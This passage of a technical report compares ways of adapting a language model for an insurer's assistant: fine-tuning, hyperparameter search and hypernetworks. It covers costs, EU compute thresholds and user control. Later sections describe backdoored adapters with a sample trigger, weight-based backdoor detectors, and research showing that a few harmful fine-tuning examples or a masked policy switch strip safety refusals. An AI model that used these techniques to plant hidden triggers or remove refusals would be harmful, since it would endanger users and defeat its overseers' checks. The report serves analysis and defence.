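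| Hypernetwork | Training data and a long training run for each starting model | One forward pass | Nothing extra after merging, but more if many adapters share a model | No approved answers, but test questions for each adapter |

### The insurer's training run and search

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a common approximation for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes:

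C ≈ 6PD

P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens processed in training. Suppose the insurer has 5,000 questions with approved answers, each pair is 300 tokens long, and training makes three passes over them. D is then 4.5 million, and fully fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ operations.

In a worked example, the European Commission assumes that an H100, a processor (GPU) widely used for AI training, runs at half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At that speed, full fine-tuning would take about seven minutes. Thinking Machines estimates that LoRA needs about two thirds of the computation, so it would take about five minutes. Real runs take longer because small batches leave a GPU partly idle, and loading the model and saving results add time, but the insurer could still expect to finish in an hour or two.

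A hyperparameter search multiplies the training time. Training 27 configurations to the end would take a little over two hours at the same ideal speed, and successive halving would reduce that to 15 or 20 minutes. Either is practical for the insurer. The extra time matters more when a single run takes days, or when a developer repeats the search for hundreds of tasks. Such a developer could search once, as preparation, and reuse the settings. But Lee and colleagues found that the best learning rate depends on the amount of data, so the reused settings may suit some tasks poorly.

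Staff time can easily cost more than computing. At five minutes per answer, writing 5,000 approved answers would take more than 400 hours. The insurer already has its answers because claims staff wrote them as part of their job, but a company without such records would have to pay for them. A hypernetwork avoids this expense, and that saving may be worth more to the company than the few minutes saved on training.

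Testing is harder to avoid. If staff spend ten minutes checking each adapted model, the check takes longer than the training run in this example. A hypernetwork cuts the time to produce the adapter to 0.2 seconds but doesn't shorten the check.

### What each question costs

A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a full training step, or roughly two operations per weight per token. If the insurer places an 8,000-token policy before every question, processing the policy takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations each time, or a quarter of a second on the same GPU. After about 1,700 questions, this adds up to as much computation as the full fine-tuning run.

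Software can store the intermediate results for a policy and reuse them for the next question, but the stored results take up memory. When Charakorn and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2b-it a 128,000-token text in its prompt, the model needed more than 12 GB of additional memory to answer. With an adapter generated from the text, it needed less than 50 MB.

A merged adapter adds nothing to the cost of an answer, but merging works only when every question uses the same adapter. If the insurer generates one adapter per policy document, its server has to apply a different one depending on the customer. Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Compress then Serve*, studied this problem with more than 1,000 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The adapters did not all fit in GPU memory, so the server kept loading and unloading them. The researchers' remedy was to approximate each adapter as

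B_iA_i ≈ UΣ_iVᵀ

where groups of similar adapters share U and V, and only the small matrix Σ_i is specific to each adapter. The server can then keep U and V in memory and swap only Σ_i. With this compression, it processed requests at 80% of the rate for a single merged adapter, which was 1.6 times the rate without compression. Uncompressed adapters had therefore cut the rate by about half.

### Time, memory and training for Doc-to-LoRA

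Charakorn and colleagues measured the cost of putting a document into the weights of Gemma-2-2b-it on a single H200, a newer GPU than the H100. These are their results on 2WikiMultihopQA, with accuracy as a share of the score the model reached with the document in its prompt:

| Method | Time per document | Additional memory | Share of in-prompt score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 0.21 seconds | 11.5 GB | 85.7% |
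| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 0.55 seconds | 3.8 GB | 84.4% |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 40 seconds | 7.8 GB | 90.1% |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 73 seconds | 79.4 GB | 70.4% |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 465 seconds | 59.9 GB | 74.5% |

Distillation on the test question is only a reference point, because the insurer can't know what a customer will ask. The realistic alternative to Doc-to-LoRA is distillation on generated questions, and Doc-to-LoRA was faster and more accurate than that method with either 5 or 25 questions. Distillation used more memory with 5 questions than with 25, probably because it processed the 5 together but split the 25 into small batches.

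The accuracy advantage was less consistent on the other two long-document tests. Distillation on 25 questions scored about 5 points above Doc-to-LoRA on MultiFieldQA and about 5 points below it on QASPER. Distillation still took about seven minutes per document on both, so the large difference in speed is much better established than the difference in accuracy.

To make this speed possible, Charakorn and colleagues first had to train the hypernetwork. A full training run took around five days on 8 H200 GPUs, or about 960 GPU-hours. They used about 3.2 million passages and trained for 100,000 steps, each covering more than 200,000 tokens. In the first 80,000 steps, the hypernetwork generated a single adapter from each whole passage. In the last 20,000, they often split the passages into chunks so that it would learn to produce adapters that work together.

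### How many documents repay the training

The total cost of adapting a model to N documents is N × C_tune with distillation and C_train + N × C_generate with a hypernetwork. Setting the two equal gives the break-even number:

N = C_train / (C_tune − C_generate)

The 960 GPU-hours are about 3.46 million GPU-seconds. N is about 7,400 documents (3.46 million divided by 465.2) compared with distillation on 25 generated questions, and about 86,500 compared with the 40-second method. For fewer than N documents, distilling each one separately takes less total GPU time.

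An insurer that issues 300 new or revised documents a year would need almost 25 years to reach 7,400. It would surely replace its starting model long before then and need a new hypernetwork, so training its own makes little economic sense. A software company that serves hundreds of insurers could reach 7,400 within months, and an insurer that downloads a finished hypernetwork avoids C_train.

The estimate of 7,400 is probably too low. The five days appear to exclude the work of generating the training questions and answers, any failed runs, and any search for the hypernetwork's own settings. If the builders needed the equivalent of five full runs, N would rise to about 37,000. A separate hyperparameter search for every distilled document would lower N. If the search quadrupled the compute per document, N would fall to about 1,900. Testing doesn't affect N if each document needs the same amount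 under both methods.

The break-even calculation also leaves out how long a user has to wait. Someone who uploads a contract and wants to ask about it immediately can't wait eight minutes for distillation, even if distillation is cheaper overall.

But prompting doesn't require that wait either, and it is much harder to beat on computation. By the arithmetic used above, a model with 2 billion weights can process an 8,000-token document in about 0.06 seconds on an H100. If an H200 is about as fast, the 960 GPU-hours would be enough to process such a document roughly 50 million times. This estimate ignores the extra computation that attention needs for long texts. Still, it suggests that the case for a generated adapter over a prompt depends much more on memory and on documents too long for the context window than on saving computation.

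### Whether a cheap adaptation is a small one

The amount of computation an adaptation takes is an unreliable guide to how much it changes the model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that fine-tuning a language model with 14.4% of its original training compute improves its general performance by only about 2%. But they also note that fine-tuning with less than a tenth of the original compute can have a significant effect on narrow tasks.

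Two training runs can use the same number of operations and produce models that behave differently. Changing the learning rate doesn't change the number of operations, but in experiments by Lee and colleagues, too high a rate was enough to make LoRA's accuracy collapse.

Generating an adapter from a text can make the model worse at answering unrelated questions. Charakorn and colleagues had Doc-to-LoRA generate an adapter from one sentence, "You are a useful assistant", and then asked the model SQuAD questions without the passages. The sentence is irrelevant to the questions, so the adapter should have made almost no difference. But the model scored 0.096 with the adapter, compared with 0.201 with the sentence in its prompt and 0.211 after ordinary distillation of the sentence, which takes far more compute than generating an adapter.

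Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every question in its training data was. They expect that adding unrelated questions to that data would help, but they haven't tested this. The result comes from a single 2-billion-weight model, but it is enough to refute the claim that a change that takes little compute must be small. Safety behaviour is another counterexample, since training on a few examples can be enough to weaken a model's refusals.

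### A legal threshold based on compute

European law partly relies on training compute to judge how much a modification has changed a model. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The guidelines' indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

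The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more computation with a large model than with a small one. Under the formula 6PD, the number of weights cancels out when a company fine-tunes the whole model, so the test depends only on the ratio of new tokens to original tokens. If the original developer trained the insurer's model on 15 trillion tokens, the insurer would cross the threshold at 5 trillion, but it plans to use only 4.5 million.

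A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed figure instead. This is one third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model counts as posing systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The lower figure is about 150,000 times the compute used in the insurer's run.

Hyperparameter optimisation and hypernetworks hardly change the result. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only computation that contributes directly to updates of the model's weights, so the discarded runs of a hyperparameter search probably don't count. The guidelines don't mention hypernetworks. The broader count for systemic-risk models excludes the training of auxiliary models but includes the training of any weights that a developer merges into such a model. A generated adapter could arguably fall under either rule. Even if all of Doc-to-LoRA's 960 GPU-hours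 counted, they would come to about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations at the speed assumed for the H100, about a twentieth of the lower fixed figure.

The European Commission leaves out such modifications deliberately. According to its *General FAQ*, the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. Few modifications may currently meet the threshold, according to the guidelines, which describe it as mainly forward-looking. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) compares possible triggers for regulating companies that modify models. It lists as an advantage that compute is relatively easy to measure, and as the main drawback that a compute threshold misses modifications that take little computation but still increase risk.

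Lowering the threshold would not solve this problem. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that the United States count fine-tuning towards its own compute threshold once the fine-tuning uses more than 15% of the original compute. That could catch the developers they are concerned with, who use extensive fine-tuning to raise a model's capabilities, but the threshold would still be about 500,000 times too high to cover the insurer.

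According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing compute rules also rely on figures that companies report themselves, and no regulator has an independent technical way to check them. The European guidelines accept estimates within a margin of 30%. Inaccurate figures matter for a developer close to the threshold, but not for one as far below it as the insurer.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, and they call for case-by-case assessment. A company that removed a model's refusals with little compute might therefore still count as a provider if the change in systemic risk were significant. The FAQ makes this reading harder to defend, because it says that modifiers become providers specifically when they use more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

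If the insurer became a provider, it would have duties about documentation, copyright and training data. The duty to evaluate a model for dangerous behaviour applies only to models with systemic risk, which the insurer's is not, so these rules would not require it to check whether its assistant still refuses to write a fake repair invoice.

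## What each method lets the user control

If the insurer's tests show that its assistant has stopped refusing harmful requests, the insurer's options depend on how it adapted the model. Users' control depends on what they can specify, how precisely they can specify it, whether they can inspect the result, whether they can undo it, and whether several adaptations work together.

| | Fine-tuning | Hyperparameter optimisation | Hypernetwork |
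|---|---|---|---|
| What can the user specify? | Example answers, comparisons or rewards | A score and a range of settings | A text, such as a job description or a policy |
| How precisely? | Closely for questions like the examples, less so elsewhere | Exactly for the score, not at all for anything outside it | Only as well as the hypernetwork learned to convert that kind of text |
| Can the user inspect the result? | The data is readable, the weights are not | The log of settings and scores is readable | The text is readable, the adapter is not |
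| Can the user undo it? | Yes, with a separate adapter or a copy of the starting model | Yes, by returning to another saved run | Yes, by removing the adapter or editing the text |
| Can the user combine adaptations? | Yes, by retraining on both datasets | Partly, by scoring several aims in one search | Yes, but with large losses so far |

### Examples, scores and texts

In fine-tuning, the insurer specifies behaviour through examples and can't give the training run a rule. It can add examples of refused requests for fake invoices to its approved answers. But if every refusal in the data concerns invoices, the loss doesn't determine how the model should respond to a request for a false witness statement.

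A search works from a score, and the insurer can put more than one aim into it:

score = accuracy on claims questions − w × harmful-response rate

Suppose one configuration gets 92% of claims questions right and answers 8% of harmful requests, while another gets 90% right and answers 1%. The second scores higher when w is above about 0.29. Choosing w means deciding how much accuracy to give up for each point cut from the rate of harmful answers. But if every configuration produces a model that writes the fake invoice, no value of w will select one that refuses.

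A hypernetwork takes a text as input, which is the easiest of the three methods' inputs for claims staff to write. But they can't tell what the text does to the weights, and a hypernetwork trained on one kind of text may fail on another. *vSFT* started from a published Doc-to-LoRA hypernetwork, which had been trained to help a model answer questions about documents. When the input was instead instructions and feedback for an AI agent, the agent's success rate was close to zero until the hypernetwork was trained further on that kind of text. A hypernetwork that helps the insurer's model recall a policy might likewise fail to make it follow an instruction such as "always give the deadline first".

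Rewording a text can also change how well its adapter works. *LatentSkill* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used SHINE's design to turn written skills for agents into adapters for Qwen3-8B. It tested the agent on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. With adapters made from the original skill texts, the agent completed 74.3% of one set of 140 tasks. Paraphrasing the texts lowered this to 67.9% and reordering their sections lowered it to 69.3%, while removing the formatting made no difference. When the skill text was in the prompt instead, paraphrasing lowered the score by only 2.2 points, from 52.9%. The drop from paraphrasing was nine tasks with the adapter and three with the prompt, so chance may account for some of the gap. The insurer should still test an adapter again after any rewording, even if the meaning is the same.

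### Compliance2LoRA: safety policies as switches

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, built a hypernetwork whose user can switch safety policies on and off. There are eight policies, on harassment, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy and intellectual property. Each is a short text with an aim and three rules, and a ninth text allows the model to answer requests that break none of them. The system generates an adapter as follows:

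1. A frozen text encoder turns each policy into a vector.
2. Attention layers combine the vectors into one. A mask, with a 1 or a 0 for each policy, determines which vectors enter the calculation.
3. A small network turns the combined vector into A and B matrices, which all layers of the language model share.

The researchers trained the hypernetwork as carefully for policies being switched off as for policies being switched on. For each harmful request, the language model wrote one answer with all the policies in its prompt and another with the relevant policy left out. The hypernetwork first learned to reproduce each answer under the matching mask, with no policies in the prompt. Preference training then strengthened the contrast by treating the answer written with all the policies as the preferred one when every policy was on, and as the rejected one when the relevant policy was masked.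 Masking a policy therefore does more than remove a restriction, because the hypernetwork has learned to favour what the model would write without that policy.

The tests used two DeepSeek models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The safety rate is the share of answers that Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, judged to be safe. With all the policies on, the results were:

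| | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.708 | 0.800 |
| Policies in the prompt | 0.875 | 0.936 |
| Separate training on the policies | 0.845 | 0.970 |
| Compliance2LoRA | 0.901 | 0.976 |

On the larger model, Compliance2LoRA reduced the harmful-response rate from 20% to 2.4%. Separate training reduced it to 3.0%, so the results are too close to rank the two methods, and the test requests came from the same dataset as the training requests. Compliance2LoRA's clearer advantage is flexibility, because eight policies allow 256 combinations and separate training needs a new model for each one. An insurer that wants only two versions of its assistant would gain much less.

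Masking a policy lowered the safety rate in most categories. The fall was smaller for violence, where the starting model already tended to refuse without reasoning about a policy. With the relevant policy masked, a 7-billion-weight model given only the supervised stage of training still had a safety rate of 0.909, well above the starting model's 0.800.

The same switch can therefore restrict what a model does or permit more. The insurer's fraud investigators might want a model that will explain how people forge repair invoices, and masking the crime policy could give them one. A customer who reached that version would get the same help, so the insurer would have to set the mask on its own server and keep the investigators' version separate from the customers' version.

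The switches also affect one another. Pathmanathan and Huang masked two policies at a time, a combination absent from the training data, and had a GPT model count the answers whose reasoning discussed each policy. When they masked privacy and sexual content on the larger model, the count for privacy fell from 172 to 79 and the count for sexual content from 97 to 66, but the count for misinformation, a policy they had left on, rose from 266 to 359. The other two methods didn't give independent control of each policy either. Removing the same two policies from the prompt lowered the count for misinformation from 226 to 143, and using separately trained models lowered it from 256 to 174.

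These tests covered new combinations of the training policies, so they are weak evidence of how the hypernetwork would handle policies it has never processed, such as a rule the insurer writes about repair invoices.

### Updating an agent from a supervisor's words

The insurer may not know what to specify until the assistant makes a mistake. *vSFT* generates a new adapter after each failure:

1. An agent attempts a task.
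2. If it fails, a supervisor model reads the record of the attempt and writes a diagnosis, along with advice that might apply to other tasks.
3. The hypernetwork reads the agent's instructions, some worked examples and the most recent feedback, and generates an adapter.
4. The new adapter replaces the old one, and the agent tries again, up to ten times in all.

The software adds each adapter to the unchanged starting weights, so replacing a bad adapter removes its effect on the weights. The hypernetwork's input text is also a readable record of what went into each version. A supervisor could delete a mistaken piece of advice and regenerate the adapter, whereas removing the effect of one example from a fine-tuned model usually means retraining it.

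A 4-billion-weight agent that supervised itself completed 92.7% of ALFWorld tasks with this method, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar settings. Reflexion, which puts written feedback in the prompt, completed 78.8%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 49.0% for this method and 30.8% for Reflexion. A stronger supervisor usually helped, but the most capable of the 12 supervisors tested on WebShop did not give the best result.

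Much of the gain came from the repeated attempts. On the first attempt, the agent completed only 64.7% of ALFWorld tasks and 24.5% of WebShop tasks. Both simulations show whether an attempt succeeded, but an insurer's chat window doesn't. If the assistant quotes the wrong deadline, nobody can write feedback until someone notices the error, and by then the customer may have acted on it.

### Removing an adapter or changing its strength

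The insurer can restore the starting model by unloading the adapter, whether it was fine-tuned or generated by a hypernetwork. After full fine-tuning, the insurer needs a saved copy of the original weights, which is about 16 GB for its model. A hyperparameter search doesn't itself change any weights, so it leaves nothing to undo, but the insurer can return to a rejected configuration only if it kept the weights trained with that configuration or trains them again.

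Between on and off there is the strength s, which scales an adapter after training. Yu and colleagues tried nine strengths for their generated skills:

| Strength s | Familiar settings | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adapter) | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Best value found | 74.3%, at 0.6 | 70.9%, at 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 22.9% | 8.2% |

The useful range of adapter strengths was narrow. At a strength of 1.2, the agent did much worse than with no adapter. The best strength also varied by task: using 0.6 for everything lowered scores by up to 22 points on one type of task in unfamiliar settings, compared with the best strength for that type. The best scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best strengths on the same tasks they used to report the scores.

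An insurer who wanted to use an adapter's strength as a safety control would need to know whether turning it down restores refusals before the useful behaviour disappears. These experiments can't show this, because they measured only success at household tasks.

### Combining adapters

Suppose the insurer has one adapter for home policies and another for motor policies. If both came from fine-tuning, the insurer can pool the two sets of approved answers and train again, which takes minutes by the estimate in the previous section. If a hypernetwork generated them, the obvious shortcut is to add their weight changes together.

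*Latent Merger* tested this on adapters that Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE had generated from short passages. Each merged adapter had to answer questions about every passage in its group. The scores are F1 on SQuAD:

| Passages per adapter | Doc-to-LoRA, added | Doc-to-LoRA, Latent Merger | SHINE, added | SHINE, Latent Merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 66.8 | 66.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 30.9 | 50.7 | 12.2 | 50.2 |
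| 5 | 22.9 | 29.8 | 0.0 | 39.8 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 30.2 |

Simple addition fails partly because generated adapters resemble one another. If N adapters all have length 1 and the average cosine similarity between them is c, their sum has length

√(N + N(N − 1)c)

SHINE's adapters had an average similarity of 0.89, so the sum of ten is about 9.5 times as long as one adapter. Adapters fine-tuned on the same passages had a similarity close to zero, so the sum of ten would be only about 3.2 times as long. *LatentSkill*, which uses SHINE's design, did badly at only 1.2 times the normal strength, so a collapse at 9.5 times is unsurprising. Length is only part of the problem, because the score was still only 21.7 when the researchers scaled the sum of ten SHINE adapters back to normal length.

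The Latent Merger method combines the hypernetwork's intermediate vectors before its last layers turn them into A and B. It averages the vectors and adds a correction from a small trained network. It scores higher than addition, but its score still falls steeply as the number of passages grows, because one rank-8 adapter has to hold the content of all of them.

The researchers did not test conflicting sources, which an insurer would have as soon as it revised a policy. If last year's document allows 30 days to report a theft and this year's allows 14, nobody knows which deadline a merged adapter would give. The insurer can avoid this problem by keeping a separate adapter for each document and loading the one that matches the customer's policy.

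Skills may combine better than documents if someone splits them into parts first. Yu and colleagues combined a skill for examining objects under a lamp with one for picking objects up and putting them away. On 31 lamp tasks, the lamp skill alone succeeded 21 times, and adding the two skills' adapters together gave 20 successes. The researchers then split both texts into parts, generated an adapter for each part, and included the advice common to both skills only once. That version succeeded 25 times, four more than the lamp skill alone. This is enough to justify trying the method, but a gain that small on one pair of skills doesn't show that it works in general.

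### What the weights reveal about an adapter's purpose

The insurer might download an adapter from a public repository without its training data. It could test the adapter's answers, but a hidden trigger might never come up in testing. Several researchers have therefore tried to judge adapters from their weights alone.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which make a model behave normally until a certain phrase appears. In one of the paper's examples, the model outputs "HACKED" after the token "cf". The detector computes five statistics for the weight change to each of the four attention matrices in a single layer, such as the size of the change and how far one direction dominates it. A simple classifier turns the 20 numbers into a score.

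For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion weights, the detector was calibrated on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, and it then correctly classified all 50 new adapters of each kind. But the test used the same two types of trigger as the calibration, and the simulated attackers did not try to evade the detector. Each model also needed its own detector, so the insurer would have to build or obtain hundreds of labelled adapters for its 8-billion-weight model.

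Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested whether an adapter's weights can be used to detect what it was trained to do. The small, single-author study used 38 adapters for one 3-billion-weight model. Some came from ordinary supervised training, and others from preference training with the labels reversed, so that the model learned to prefer either harmful or unhelpful answers. Paul measured the detector by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random adapter from one group above a random adapter from the other. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

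The AUC was 1.00 for every pair of groups. However, the detector may have distinguished ordinary from harmful adapters by their training method, which also differed. Comparing harmful with unhelpful adapters is a fairer test, because they had the same training settings and differed only in their data. That test included only about five adapters.

A detector calibrated on preference-trained adapters failed completely on adapters that Paul built without training, by writing a chosen direction straight into the weights. It rated every one of these as more normal than every preference-trained adapter, an AUC of 0.00. Paul's adapters also made the model produce gibberish, so the result may be weak evidence about working adapters made in an unfamiliar way. It still shows that a low score from such a detector doesn't prove an adapter is safe.

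The detector's score was less closely linked to behaviour. The harmful adapters answered 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary ones, as judged by a small version of Llama Guard. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the detector's score and the harmful-response rate was 0.72, but most of that correlation came from the gap between ordinary and altered adapters. The detector rated the unhelpful adapters as clearly altered, yet they answered only 15.3% of harmful requests.

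Generated adapters would probably need their own detectors. Both studies examined only attention matrices, while Doc-to-LoRA changes only a matrix in each MLP, so neither detector would have anything to measure. SHINE changes attention matrices, but *Latent Merger* found that SHINE's adapters were 25 to 34 times as large as adapters fine-tuned on the same passages. A detector calibrated on fine-tuned adapters could easily flag SHINE's as tampered with because of their size. For now, the insurer can use weight inspection to decide which adapters to examine first, but it still has to test how the adapted model answers.

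### When a provider hosts the training

So far the insurer has had the model's weights on its own machines. In hosted fine-tuning, a provider trains the model and the customer uses it over the internet, so the customer controls only what the provider's interface exposes. The insurer can't search over the rank or the choice of layers if the provider fixes them, and it can't inspect, scale or merge the adapter's weights if the provider doesn't release them.

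Rules about training data can also limit what the insurer specifies. A filter that rejects any file containing harmful requests could block the fake-invoice examples, even though each one ends in a refusal. The insurer can easily undo the change only while the provider still offers the starting model. Before uploading any data, the insurer should check the provider's current terms on these points and whether it can test the finished model with its own harmful requests.

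## How fine-tuning changes inherited safety behaviour

When the insurer tests its finished assistant with harmful requests, it may find that the assistant refuses fewer of them than the starting model did, even though the training data contained nothing harmful. The usual argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. The starting model's refusals depend on its weights.
2. The loss on the new task doesn't reward the model for keeping those refusals.
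3. Training on the new task changes the weights in ways that affect the refusals.

Together they imply that fine-tuning can make a model less safe without anyone intending it. They don't imply that it must, or by how much, so separate experiments are needed to test the effect.

### The first demonstration

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models for *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. One was Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model with 7 billion weights. The other was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted and trained on data the researchers uploaded. They tested both with 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmful-response rate below is the share of answers that scored 5.

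| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |

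The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took only five gradient steps for Llama-2. The benign datasets weakened safety less, but they are much closer to what the insurer would use. Benign training weakened safety most consistently in several categories, one of which was fraud and deception, which includes requests for a fake repair invoice.

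Later experiments found both much larger and much smaller effects. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned two chat models on three benign tasks. The harmful-response rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries, to 15.4% after database queries, and to 3.3% after GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT started at 1.8% and never went above 2.9%.

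Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, also trained a Llama-2-7B model on GSM8K, but their rate ended at 66.0%. They started from the version without safety training and added their own, using 10,000 examples, whereas Meta put its chat model through repeated rounds of reinforcement learning. The lighter safety training probably explains much of the gap, although the two studies also used different judges, test requests and training settings. The insurer can't predict its own result from the task alone, because a published figure for the same data may come from a starting model with much weaker safety training.

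### Checking the premises

There is good evidence that refusals depend on the weights. In the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B without safety training answered 68.6% of the harmful requests harmfully, compared with none for the chat version. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) provides more direct evidence. Removing about 3% of the weights in Llama-2 chat models destroyed their safety but left them otherwise useful.

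However, fine-tuning doesn't alter protections outside the weights, such as a system prompt or a filter that checks answers on the insurer's server. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found that open models became less safe without their default system prompts.

The premise that the loss doesn't reward refusals holds as long as the insurer's training data contains none. But training on such a loss doesn't necessarily make refusals less likely. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradient of a task loss with the gradient of a loss on safe answers to harmful requests. The cosine similarity was 0.02 when all the task data was benign, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. On benign data the two gradients were almost at right angles, so a small step on the task should have had little effect on safety.

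In a space with so many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. If refusals depended on 1,000 directions, a random change to the 8 billion weights in the insurer's model would have about one eight-millionth of its squared length in those directions. So it isn't obvious why benign training should affect refusals at all.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose an answer. They approximate the loss of safety after a small weight change Δθ as

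½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F measures how sharply the model's answers to safety-related requests change as the weights move in each direction. Training may begin at right angles to the sensitive directions, but the task's gradient changes as the weights move, and it can turn towards them. If it does, the distance moved along the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to t², where t is training time. The damage depends on the square of that distance, so it grows at least in proportion to t⁴. Doubling the training time would then multiply this lower bound by 16.

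The proof applies to early training with very small steps. It assumes that the task's gradient turns towards the sensitive directions, which is the main point in dispute. The theory explains how safety could collapse after a harmless start, but the insurer can't use it to determine whether claims data will cause this.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked how weights change during fine-tuning. They first trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones, and recorded the direction in which each copy's weights moved. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 benign examples from Dolly. Its weights moved steadily in the harmful direction and hardly at all in the safe one, while its safety score fell from about 5 to below 1.

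This supports the third premise, but the training method is a confound. The harmful direction came from supervised training and the safe one from preference training. The benign run was also supervised, so some of its apparent drift towards harm may be common to all supervised training. Wang and colleagues did check that moving the weights along the harmful direction makes the model less safe, so the drift may cause damage even if it isn't specific to harmful training.

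### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Safety training may also leave refusals unusually easy to disturb, because they can depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. In a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers forced the version without safety training to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmful-response rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

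Safety training seems to use this shortcut. The researchers compared the safety-trained and untrained versions token by token on harmful answers, and the two differed far more in the first few tokens than later on. They call this shallow safety alignment. In simplified form, the chance of a harmful answer is

P(harmful answer) = P(opening does not refuse) × P(harmful continuation after such an opening)

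Suppose these chances are 0.01 and 0.6, so their product is 0.006. If fine-tuning raises the chance of a non-refusing opening from 0.01 to 0.3, the product rises to 0.18, thirty times as high, even though the rest of the model's behaviour is unchanged. The insurer's approved answers all begin by helping the customer, so training on them makes helpful openings more likely.

The same study followed Llama-2-7B-Chat through training on 100 harmful examples. The harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps and to 87.9% after six. The model's probabilities changed most in the opening tokens. For benign data, the study describes the mechanism only as a likely contributor.

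Safety training can be made to reach beyond the opening of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on artificial examples of answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. This cut the rate of harmful responses from 42.1% to 2.8% when an answer had already begun with five harmful tokens. The model also lost less safety in later benign fine-tuning, though harmful fine-tuning could still undo much of the protection. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that made harmful text less likely well beyond the opening. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 2.7 times as strong as under standard preference training. An insurer choosing between two starting models could ask how deep their safety training goes, but few developers publish this.

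### Sensitive directions and a limited safe region

The pruning result suggests that safety depends on a small part of the network. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment* puts that part at about 3% of individual weights, or 2.5% of the independent directions in the weight matrices. If this part served only safety, a developer could protect it and let fine-tuning change everything else.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They found the directions in which safety training had moved each model's weights the most. Then they fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the component of each weight change that lay along those directions. These components raised mathematics scores more than random components of the same size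 did, but they also made the models trained on harmful answers more harmful. Any training seems to have a strong effect along these directions.

These findings are compatible, because removing a small set of weights can destroy refusals even if harmful training changes the model in some other way. But the results make it less likely that a developer can block harmful changes by protecting one part of the weights.

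Other researchers study how far the weights can move before safety fails. Peng and colleagues took a model with weights θ₀, chose a random direction d and measured

f(α) = S(θ₀ + αd)

where S is the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, and α is the distance moved. In four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, S stayed low near α = 0 and then rose almost like a step. General ability declined gradually instead. They call the region where S stays low the safety basin. *AsFT* (2025) defines it more formally, using two random directions, as the set of bounded moves for which S stays below a chosen threshold.

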